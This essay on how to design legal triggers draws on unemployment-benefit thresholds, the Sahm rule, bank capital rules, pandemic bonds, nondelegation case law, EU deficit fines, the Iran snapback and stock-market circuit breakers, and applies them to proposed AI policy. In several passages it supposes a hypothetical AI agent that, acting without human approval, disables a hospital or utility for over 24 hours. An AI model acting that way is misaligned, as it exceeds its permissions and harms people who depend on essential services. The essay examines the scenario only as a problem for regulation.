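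The unemployment rate comes closer to the ideal trigger condition than most measurements. The US government has published a national rate every month for more than 75 years, and Congress has used unemployment as a condition for extra benefits since 1970. Two AI companies now propose similar triggers to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### How sure to be before acting

Where to set the threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let C be the cost of responding when there is no crisis. Let L be the loss that a timely response avoids in a real one, after subtracting the cost of the response itself. If the indicator crosses its threshold and the probability of a real crisis is then p, responding saves p × L on average and wastes (1 − p) × C. It is worth responding when the saving exceeds the waste, which happens when

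p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a crisis occurs in 20 of every 1,000 months, a base rate of 2 percent. An indicator catches 80 percent of crises and fires wrongly in 5 percent of the other months. It will fire in 16 crisis months and 49 quiet ones, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, about 25 percent, are real. That share is lower than most people would guess. Quiet months are so much more common than crisis months that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

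A 25 percent chance that an alarm is real justifies a response only if L is at least about three times C. If L is nine times C, the required probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, so the law should trigger the response even though three alarms in four are false. If L equals C, the required probability is 50 percent, so it should not. A law can therefore start a mild response on weak evidence and keep a drastic one for a higher threshold.

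A drafter can make alarms more reliable by requiring a second indicator to agree. If the second is as good as the first and their errors are unrelated, about 84 percent of the joint alarms will be real, but the pair will catch only 64 percent of crises. In practice, two economic indicators often go wrong for the same reason.

Waiting for better data also raises p, but it usually lowers L, because some of the damage has already happened. Lagging indicators have this problem because they move only once the harm is well under way. Suppose that by the time p reaches 90 percent, a response can prevent so little that L is a tenth of C. The response is then worth its cost only if p is above about 91 percent, so it is no longer justified, even though the alarm is probably right.

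The rule leaves out politics. If a law is triggered three times without a crisis, legislators may repeal it before a real one comes, and a cautious drafter would count this risk as part of C. The rule also requires error rates, which economists can estimate for unemployment from past recessions. There is no comparable record for an AI model's capabilities or for the computation used to train it, so anyone who sets a threshold on those is mostly guessing at p.

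### Extended unemployment benefits

In most US states, a laid-off worker can claim regular unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in the state is high enough. It uses two measurements. The *insured* rate is the share of workers with unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The *total* rate is the ordinary unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey and includes people who claim nothing, averaged over three months. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, list the formulas:

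| Measurement | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured rate (all states) | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 8% | As for 6.5% | 20 |

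Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that this program has played "almost no role" in providing timely stimulus during recessions, even though on paper it is a model trigger law, with public data and a response that most people would call helpful. In the 2001 recession, the national total unemployment rate peaked at 6.3 percent, so only a few states qualified. The total-rate triggers are easier to reach, but as of 2019, no more than 11 states had adopted them at any time outside 2009 to 2013. States normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks of benefits, but the federal government paid all of it from 2009 to 2013.

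The mandatory trigger has also become harder to reach without anyone changing its threshold. The insured rate counts only people who claim benefits, and in 2018, 28 percent of unemployed Americans were receiving regular benefits. At that share, an insured rate of 5 percent would correspond very roughly to total unemployment of 18 percent, though the share rises in recessions, when more of the unemployed have been laid off and qualify. A state that makes benefits difficult to claim also lowers its insured rate, which makes its residents less likely to get the extension.

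The comparison with earlier years, known as the look-back, causes a different failure, because it can end extra benefits while unemployment is still high. If unemployment jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there in a state that has adopted the total-rate triggers, the rate in the first year is double that of the year before, and the state provides extra weeks of benefits. In the second year, the rate is still double that of two years earlier. In the third year, it is 100 percent of the rate in both previous years, so the extra benefits stop. The insured-rate version works much the same way. The Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations tells claimants that benefits end if the rate falls below 5 percent or fails the comparison.

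The look-back seems to have arisen mainly because adjusting weekly claims for the season was costly and difficult, according to an earlier account cited in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021). Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids the problem, but it turns a test of whether unemployment is high into a test of whether it is still rising. During the Great Recession of 2007–09 and its aftermath, Congress had to lengthen the look-back temporarily to three years. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose abolishing it. In their simulation of a similar recession, that change alone adds $7.7 billion a year to a programme that would otherwise pay out $15.7 billion.

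Bell and colleagues describe a stranger fault. Since a change to the law in 1980, the insured rate has left out anyone who has moved from regular benefits to an extension. As more people rely on extended benefits, the rate falls and those benefits end sooner. Minnesota's extension began in May 2020 and ended that December because the official rate had dropped to 4.80 percent. The rate would have been 7.41 percent if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans collected extended benefits in the final week. Across 33 states and territories, over 300,000 people were on the programme when it ended this way, although Congress had other extensions in place or soon passed them.

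An AI law could have the same problem if its response changes the measure it depends on. If the law suspends AI agents until a month passes without an outage, the suspension itself will produce that month, whether or not anyone has fixed the agents.

### What Congress did without a trigger

Because the automatic extension did so little, Congress kept passing temporary ones. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber report in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that it has done so in every recession of the past 40 years. The programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended. But in 2008 the emergency programme started in July, earlier than it would have under a trigger set at a national unemployment rate of 6.5 percent. The rate did not pass that level until October, ten months into the recession.

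The three economists simulated the work histories of individual Americans and tested 18 designs for an automatic trigger against what Congress did between 2001 and 2015. For the same total cost, Congress's extensions reached people when jobs were scarcer, as measured by vacancies per unemployed person, than the automatic triggers would have. This runs against the conventional wisdom that measures come late when they have to wait for a legislature.

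This evidence counts against trigger laws, but it covers only two recessions and depends on Congress having found the votes each time, which it may not do in future. Even when Congress did, the benefits were unreliable. They lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021, and in January 2014 the maximum extension went from 67 weeks to none. For unemployment benefits, a trigger's main advantage would therefore be continuity, since Congress has usually been willing to extend them, if sometimes late. Someone who wants to suspend a profitable AI product cannot count on similar political will.

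Official cost estimates help explain why such triggers are hard to enact. The Congressional Budget Office compares a bill with current law, which includes no future emergency extensions, so it counts an automatic extension as new spending. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate from the simulation that if Congress would have passed extensions anyway, writing them into law in advance costs almost nothing extra. But legislators who vote for the trigger have to accept the official cost now, when they could put it off by waiting for the next recession.

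Regular unemployment insurance expanded without any national or state threshold, because each person who lost a job and qualified could claim it. Yearly spending on all unemployment benefits rose by $98 billion between 2007 and 2009, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese attribute $47 billion of this to regular claims. If a law can make a response available to each person who suffers the harm, its drafter may not need to define a crisis.

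### Firing earlier

Economists have looked for a trigger that would fire sooner. The best known is the Sahm rule, which Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households in a recession. It fires when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average of the past year. A rise in the average from 3.6 to 4.1 percent is enough, even though 4.1 percent is low by historical standards.

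The jobs report for July 2024 triggered the Sahm rule. DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026) reports an average unemployment rate of 4.13 percent against a low of 3.60 percent, which passed the threshold by 0.03 points. Sahm was on the radio when the report came out and immediately disagreed that there was a recession, according to Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator* (2024). Her reason, which she had already given to Fortune (2024), was that immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had brought more people into the workforce, and those still looking for work counted as unemployed even though nobody had laid them off. As of April 2026, the committee that dates US recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025.

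Had Congress written the rule into law, the payments would have gone out whatever Sahm thought. That might not have done much harm, because C, the harm from a false alarm, is modest for a one-off payment. It may be higher for longer unemployment benefits. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, which uses differences between states' trigger rules over five decades, finds that extensions raise unemployment substantially when benefits are still short, but hardly at all when they are already long, as in the Great Recession. An early trigger is most likely to fire while benefits are short, which is when a false alarm would raise unemployment the most.

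Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also tested Sahm triggers. After the national version fired, unemployment rose by at least another percentage point within six months in about half of the state-level cases, and it fell in none. Versions that used each state's own rate often fired just before unemployment levelled off or fell, partly because early state estimates are noisy and statisticians later revise them. Every design with a Sahm trigger also paid benefits, on average, in stronger labour markets than the same design without one, because a trigger that fires early has to do so while the labour market still looks fairly strong.

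Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that people usually build these rules to avoid false alarms, so there is still some risk of recession when a rule has not fired. This makes the rules more useful for responding to a recession than for preventing one.

### Bank capital and pandemic bonds

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open. In 1991, Congress tried to remove some of their discretion with a law that introduced *prompt corrective action*, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. (Capital is roughly what a bank's assets are worth beyond what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.) A bank below the first level must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure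 of capital, drops to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or put it under outside control.

The threshold is precise, but the measurement lags, because a bank's capital falls when it records losses, which may be long after it made the bad loans. A 2011 GAO review found that, since 2008, every bank that had gone through the process because of falling capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. Earnings, loan quality and other measurements had given earlier warning, and GAO recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger that did not depend on capital. Regulators told GAO that the rules still helped by making closures more orderly and giving banks a reason to raise capital. In most of these cases, though,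 the trigger fired correctly but too late, when L had become small.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed because too many conditions had to be met at once before they paid out. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds on the terms that some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries if a serious outbreak occurred. To protect investors from paying for a false alarm, the terms required that an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks, had killed a minimum number of people, had spread across borders and was still growing.

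The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but never triggered the bonds, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country and nearly all the deaths were in one. Covid-19 did not meet the conditions until April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. The bonds and some related contracts then paid out roughly $196 million. For a poor country at the start of an epidemic, L is far larger than the cost of sending money that turns out not to be needed, so the threshold should have been low. The bonds required near certainty because the investors, who stood to lose money from a false alarm, had to agree to the terms.

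An AI trigger law would face similar pressure. Companies that expect to bear the cost of a suspension will ask for one more confirmation or a longer waiting period, and each request will sound reasonable on its own.

### Unemployment as a trigger for AI policy

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a framework for how the US government should respond if AI disrupts employment. The framework has three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger", because people understand it and the government measures it regularly.

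In the first tier, at about 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic wants the government to prepare, for instance by giving Americans investment accounts and insuring displaced workers against lower wages in their next job. These measures are for the present economy, so they do not depend on a trigger. The second tier, at about 10 percent, would extend unemployment benefits and help people who have used theirs up. At this level, Anthropic would also support rules that slow how quickly firms displace workers, provided the rules apply to every firm. The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". It includes still longer benefits and possibly a universal basic income or new taxes on AI, though Anthropic does not yet advocate specific policies for this tier.

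OpenAI had proposed something similar in April. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the support would end when conditions stabilise. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and its summary does not define the thresholds.

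Anthropic's numbers can at least be compared with past recessions. US unemployment peaked at 10.0 percent in October 2009, 22 months after the Great Recession began and four months after it officially ended. If Congress had set the threshold at exactly 10 percent, the second tier would have started only in that peak month, and not at all in the milder recessions of 1990 and 2001. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese also propose a 10 percent trigger, but only as the last of several, after benefits have been lengthened at lower rates. Anthropic criticises Extended Benefits for starting late and unevenly and suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states, but it gives no lower threshold for them. "Historical peaks" would also need a definition, since unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933.

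A greater problem is that AI could do a lot of damage without raising unemployment much. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four illustrative scenarios for the next 30 years, without giving probabilities. In the harshest, the number of workers falls by 6 percent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points, because most of the people who stop working leave the labour force and so don't count as unemployed.

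That would raise unemployment from its November 2026 level of 4.0 percent to about 6 percent, which is below Anthropic's second tier and even below the 6.5 percent trigger for Extended Benefits. If the increase were spread over 30 years, at less than a tenth of a point a year, it would not meet the Sahm rule either, because a trigger that depends on speed cannot detect a slow rise in unemployment, however large. The same losses would probably meet the rule if they came within two or three years.

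Unemployment can fall even as jobs are lost, as it did in the United States in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs where analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, but unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) also reports that hourly wages had risen by 3 percent over the year while prices had risen by 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought less. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". The Sahm rule's latest reading, published a day earlier in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 2* (2026), was 0.00. A trigger based on unemployment would have registered an improvement that month, though one month's figures do not establish a trend and these do not identify AI as the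 cause.

Anthropic anticipates part of this objection. It says people may keep their jobs while pay and job quality get worse, and it wants governments to watch wages, labour-force participation, underemployment and labour's share of national income. But the framework sets no thresholds for these measures, so they would inform officials without triggering anything.

A partial remedy is to add the share of people in their prime working years, usually ages 25 to 54, who have a job. This share falls when people stop looking for work, and retirement affects it less than the overall employment rate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes ending extra benefits only when unemployment has fallen and this share has risen. A drafter could also use the share to start the response. It would still miss falling wages, and average wages are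 an unreliable trigger because the average can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the calculation.

Triggers for an AI disruption also need a suitable rule for ending the support. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. In a lasting fall, the present look-back would end the extra benefits in the third year, because high unemployment would by then be normal. Anthropic's tiers avoid this problem because they depend on the level of unemployment. But Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse, and nobody may be able to tell which of the two has begun when a trigger fires.

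### Does the law need to know the cause?

OpenAI's condition is disruption caused by AI, while Anthropic's is unemployment from any cause. The difference matters because a banking crisis or a pandemic could also push unemployment to 10 percent. Output can help identify the cause. In an ordinary recession, production and employment fall together, whereas in Anthropic's third tier, unemployment is extreme while the economy produces more than ever. But firms may also use a recession to replace workers with AI, and then output would fall even though AI had caused some of the job losses.

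Dynan and colleagues doubt that aid should depend on why someone lost their job. The US has tried this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. It offered training, longer benefits and, for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job, payments covering half the difference in wages. (Its authorisation has lapsed, and it does not cover anyone who lost a job after June 2022.) Officials had to establish that trade was responsible for the job losses. Dynan and colleagues argue that this could be especially hard with AI because it affects the whole economy at once. They also ask whether it is fair to help someone who lost a job to an AI system but not someone who lost a job to some other machine. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* similarly criticises OpenAI's proposal to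 help workers in particular industries, comparing it to the trade programme's narrow eligibility.

Under regular unemployment insurance, a laid-off worker does not have to prove why her employer no longer needed her. For wage insurance, Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise that would cover job losses from large structural changes of any kind but not from ordinary turnover. Evidence of such changes could include mass layoffs, shrinking employment in an occupation, or large pay cuts among those who find new work. Statisticians can measure all of these without deciding how much AI contributed.

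This works for income support because an error about the cause does little harm. If a law pays longer benefits during a recession that has nothing to do with AI, the money still goes to people who need it, so C is small. It does not work for the rules Anthropic would support at the same level of unemployment to slow the displacement of workers by AI. In a recession with another cause, they would burden firms without addressing the problem, so C is much larger. The two responses therefore need separate conditions under the firing rule, even if both concern jobs, and the one that restricts AI needs evidence about the cause.

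Anthropic recommends a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector, and wants AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their products. That would help, but it would not produce a number as simple as the unemployment rate. If employment among paralegals fell by a fifth, someone would still have to decide whether the cause was AI, a weak market for legal services or firms moving the work abroad. Much of the data for that decision would come from the companies that sell the AI.

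## Choosing who declares that the condition is met

Deciding whether AI caused a fall in employment takes judgement, and whoever decides will have interests of their own. An official who has to sign the declaration will think about blame as well as the harm to society. If she declares a crisis and there is none, the companies she shut down will know that she made the mistake, but if she waits and the crisis is real, she can say that the evidence was incomplete.

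Suppose a response is worth starting at a probability of 10 percent, but the official expects four times as much blame for a false alarm as for waiting. If blame replaces C and L in the threshold formula, she will wait until the probability reaches 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent. A drafter can try to find a certifier with less to fear, or change the consequences the certifier faces.

### The possible certifiers

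| Certifier | Main advantage | How it can avoid declaring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula fed by published statistics | Speed, and nobody has to take the blame | The figures come late, or someone changes the method |
| Independent agency | Expertise and access to confidential data | It commissions another study |
| Minister or president | Can act within hours and answers to voters | He names another cause, or says nothing |
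| Court | Independence from the government and the company | It cannot start a case, and can dismiss one on procedural grounds |
| Political council | Represents those who must carry out the response | Members trade votes or keep the matter off the agenda |
| The regulated company | Usually knows first | It does not run the test, or reads the result narrowly |

A formula comes closest to removing the need for a certifier, but people still have to collect the numbers. The US has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey. Two months earlier, President Trump had dismissed the head of the agency that publishes the rate, hours after a weak jobs report. A formula also needs a statistic. No published series records whether an AI agent disabled a hospital without a person's approval, so the hypothetical AI law needs someone to investigate.

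An expert agency is the obvious choice to declare that the condition is met, but it may still be unwilling to do so. Regulators in the savings and loan crisis knew a great deal about the insolvent institutions they left open. Politicians can act very quickly when they want the response, as many of the attorneys general who certified the abortion bans did, and very slowly when they dislike it. Courts are slow in either case, so they are more useful for checking another certifier's decision than for making the first one.

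The regulated company knows the most about whether the condition is met, but it also has the strongest incentive to deny it. AI developers already judge their own models under their voluntary commitments. A trigger law would probably work best if the company supplied evidence and someone else decided whether the condition was met.

### What Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone. A company facing a suspension would probably argue that Congress had unlawfully handed that power to whoever declares the condition met. A merchant's lawyer tried this argument against a trigger law in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1813.

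Congress had banned imports from Britain and France because both were interfering with American shipping. The ban expired in May 1810, and on the same day Congress passed an act that could revive it. If either country stopped interfering, the president was to proclaim this, and the other country then had three months to stop too. If it did not, the ban would return against that country alone. In November 1810 President Madison proclaimed that France had complied. The ship *Aurora* left Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans in February, after the ban on British goods had come back into force, and officials seized its cargo.

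The cargo owner's lawyer argued that this arrangement gave a presidential proclamation "the force of a law". The government's lawyer replied that Congress had only specified what evidence would establish a fact. The Court agreed with the government and saw no reason why Congress should not revive an act "either expressly or conditionally".

The Court did not ask whether the fact was true, which was doubtful because the French promise came with conditions and France went on seizing American ships. Madison had also proclaimed in 1809 that Britain had complied, and had to withdraw the proclamation when the British government disowned the agreement behind it. So the case that made trigger laws constitutional in the United States also involved a president who was too eager to certify that the condition was met.

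Later cases allowed officials to judge as well as to find facts. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a law that let the president suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from any country whose own duties he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". According to LexPlug's summary, *Field v. Clark*, Justice Lamar objected that the *Aurora* law had depended on a clear event, while this one depended on the president's view of policy. In *J. W. Hampton* (1928), the Court upheld a law under which the president adjusted tariffs to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice Taft, quoted in Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, wrote that Congress may not give up its legislative power but that each branch may call on the others for help.

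*Hampton* also supplied the test that courts still use: whether Congress has laid down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the official's authority, with standards definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the official has obeyed them. In that case, telephone companies had to pay whatever was "sufficient" to subsidise service for rural areas, schools and some other users. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. By six votes to three, the Court refused to require one, partly because Congress could satisfy such a rule by setting a limit too high to restrain anyone, such as $5 trillion.

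A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. Three justices dissented in the 2025 case and would have applied the test much more strictly. But according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court's interest in a stricter test is fading, and in June 2026 the justices declined another opportunity to adopt one, as Clark (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*.

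Congress therefore has considerable freedom to let an agency decide whether the condition in an AI trigger law is met. It could certainly ask an agency to determine whether an outage lasted 24 hours, and probably also whether an AI system "poses a serious risk to essential services", if it listed what the agency must consider. The Court expects more guidance when a decision will affect the entire national economy, and a suspension of widely used AI agents might do so. In that case, the act itself should define the agents, the harm and the length of the suspension.

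There are some things a drafter should avoid:

- **Giving a private body the last word.** In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld one that let coal companies propose prices to an agency, which made the decision. A private AI testing firm could likewise recommend a finding. In 2025 the Court said it did not matter how often the agency agreed, as long as nothing took effect without its approval.
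- **Leaving the response vague.** In February 2026 the Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the president's tariffs. Three justices added that Congress must speak clearly when it grants such a major power. As the law firm Dorsey & Whitney points out, that part of the opinion is not binding, but a drafter can easily satisfy it by writing "suspend" where she means suspend.
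- **Letting an official rewrite the act.** Congress once gave the president authority to cancel spending items that were already law. The Court struck this down in *Clinton v. City of New York*, because both chambers and the president must agree on a change to a statute, according to *The Supreme Court's Avoidance of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2000). An agency may end a suspension when it finds a fact that the act names. It should not have authority to delete parts of the act.

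Choosing the official has become harder. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, it cannot be someone whom Congress can remove. On June 29, 2026, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service expects this to reach the members of dozens of similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026), though the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate case. If a new federal law gives the decision to an "independent" agency, the president can probably fire the agency's officials for declaring a crisis or for refusing to.

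The same report suggests that Congress could require a minimum attendance or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. For most purposes, this would restrain a president who controls a bare majority. In a trigger law, it would help those who oppose a declaration. The drafter could avoid this by having the response begin when a threshold is crossed and requiring four of the five commissioners to vote to stop it.

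### A reversed vote on European deficits

The European Union tried a similar reversal after its debt crisis to punish governments that ran excessive deficits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011) covers countries that use the euro. The Council, made up of ministers from member governments, first decides that a country has failed to correct its deficit. Within 20 days, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of the Council, roughly 55 percent of the voting countries and 65 percent of their population, rejects it within ten days. According to a European Parliament summary, the reversed vote was meant to trigger sanctions "more automatically".

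The first real test came in 2016. On July 12, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had fallen well short of the Council's recommendations (Council of the EU, *Excessive deficit procedure*, 2016). Portugal's GDP had been €179.37 billion, so its fine should have been €358.7 million.

But the regulation also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if there were exceptional economic circumstances or if the country sent a "reasoned request". Portugal sent one on July 18, citing its past reforms, its promises for 2016 and 2017, and the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) rejects parts of this case. It finds that there were no exceptional circumstances, since the Portuguese economy was growing, and that the fine was small enough to be compatible with the deficit target, despite Portugal's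 claim to the contrary. But it accepts the past reforms and new promises as sufficient and cancels the fine.

Spain, which was struggling to form a government at the time, also paid nothing and got two more years to reduce its deficit. Bion explains in *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* that the reversed vote protected the Commission's proposal, as designed, but the Commission had proposed zero fines. Most euro countries would have had to vote for fines to impose them, and they were unwilling to do so.

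No country has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit. A 2024 reform reduced the fines to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, according to BTA's *EC to Propose Opening Excessive Deficit Procedure for Bulgaria, Commissioner Dombrovskis Says*. The smaller fines may be easier to impose. In June 2026, ten countries were in the excessive deficit procedure. Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reports that an EU official saw "no reason" to move nine of them to the next stage, although the Commission thought France was at risk of missing its spending target.

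Two governments have paid fines under the 2011 regulation, both for misreporting figures. Spain paid €18.9 million in 2015 over the accounts of the Valencia region, and Austria paid €26.8 million in 2018 over those of Salzburg. The article on false statistics does not use a reversed vote. Ministers were apparently willing to impose a modest fine for something that had plainly happened. No voting rule could make the Commission propose a large fine during a political crisis.

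### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers also used a reversed vote, but with a different certifier. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231 but allowed any participant in the deal to complain of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed to pass one, the old sanctions came back, so diplomats called this the "snapback".

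A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Under the snapback, they needed a resolution to stop the old sanctions from returning, and France, Britain or the United States could veto it.

France, Germany and Britain complained on August 28, 2025. They had offered to hold off if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes. On September 26, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months of talks also received four, and the sanctions returned the following night.

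Governments still dispute whether the UN sanctions returned lawfully. Iran, Russia and China said that the three European governments had no right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in 2020. The EU restored its own sanctions within two days, while Russia and China treated the UN sanctions as void.

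An earlier attempt had already failed after a similar argument. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, although it had left the deal two years before, on the grounds that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 Council members rejected this claim, and the Council's president took no action. In both disputes, much of the argument was about who was entitled to complain. The drafters could have settled that in a sentence or two, at least for a country that had left the deal.

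The snapback did what the EU's reversed vote was supposed to do, because opponents of the sanctions could not block them in the Security Council. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's uranium limits since July 2019, and any one of the European governments could have complained at any time in the next six years. They preferred to keep negotiating, and complained only seven weeks before their right to do so expired.

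A reversed vote makes it hard for opponents to overturn an official's declaration, but it doesn't make the official more willing to declare in the first place. It could even make her more hesitant, since she knows that a mistake would be hard to undo. The snapback handled this better than the EU rules because it took only one willing government out of several to start it, while the EU rules depended on the Commission.

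### Making a certifier decide

The simplest remedy is a deadline. The Commission met its 20-day deadline in 2016, but the deadline guaranteed only that it would answer. In the US, federal courts can order an agency to make a decision that it has unlawfully withheld, though they usually cannot dictate the result. The statute that allows this does not cover the president, so a drafter who wants a court to enforce the deadline should assign the decision to the head of an agency. The *Slaughter* decision does not affect this remedy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work.

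Under a stronger version, the condition counts as met if the official says nothing by the deadline. The response then starts unless the official objects. This is probably safe when Congress writes the consequence into the act, but it is riskier if silence gives a private firm's report the force of law. The telephone rules in *Consumers' Research* contained a "deemed approved" clause, and the Court accepted it because the agency had reviewed the figures before the clause took effect.

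A duty to publish reasons helps only if the act limits which reasons count. The Council published careful reasons for cancelling Portugal's fine, and they show that a promise of better behaviour was enough. An AI law could separate the finding from the decision about what to do. The agency would determine whether the agent caused the outage, and the act would forbid it to consider how much a suspension would cost or what the company had promised since. If the legislature wants someone to weigh those costs, it can give that job to a different person under an openly labelled override.

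Letting a second body declare that the condition is met makes a missed crisis less likely but a false alarm more likely. Suppose each of two agencies has a 50 percent chance of declaring in a real crisis and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they decide independently and either can act, the chance of a declaration in a real crisis rises to 75 percent and the chance of a false alarm to almost 10 percent. The gain is smaller if both answer to the same president. Even then, a health or energy regulator would hear complaints from hospitals and power companies, while a cybersecurity agency may hear mostly from technology firms.

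Finally, a company should not be able to block a declaration by withholding evidence. The act can create a presumption that the condition is met if the company does not hand over its records in time. A company whose logs clear its agent will want to produce them, so failing to do so is some evidence against it. But the outage may have destroyed the logs, so the company should have a chance to rebut the presumption quickly. The EU regulation has related protections for a government accused of false statistics. The Commission may inspect the government's accounts on site, but must hear its side before proposing a fine. The act also needs to specify a substitute, such as the last published rate or a second series, for when the government fails to publish a figure, as in October 2025.

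These remedies would substantially change the agency's written confirmation in the invented AI law. After a hospital, power company or water company reported an outage of more than 24 hours, the head of the cybersecurity agency would have ten days to publish a finding on whether an agent acting without approval caused it. The relevant health or energy regulator could also make the finding. The suspension would begin if the developer withheld its logs and could not explain why, or if neither regulator had answered after ten days. A president who wanted to protect the developer could still pressure both regulators to clear the agent, but the regulators would have to do so in writing and give reasons that the hospital could challenge in court.

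## Choosing the response: what stock market halts show

Stock exchanges avoid the problem of a reluctant certifier by halting trading automatically. When a share index falls far enough, computers stop trading nationwide within seconds, and it restarts after a fixed time. These *circuit breakers* are the most fully automatic triggers in wide use. In the US they are exchange rules that a regulator approves, so they are not strictly trigger laws. But traders can watch the index approach the threshold, so circuit breakers are good evidence of what people do when they see a response coming.

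### How the US halts work

The condition is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms, describes the mechanics of a halt. A shared data system receives a new index value every second and compares it with the thresholds. Fifteen minutes after a halt begins, the exchanges start to reopen each share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Nobody has to certify that the market is calm again. In 2020 the main exception to this automation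 was the futures exchange in Chicago, where staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

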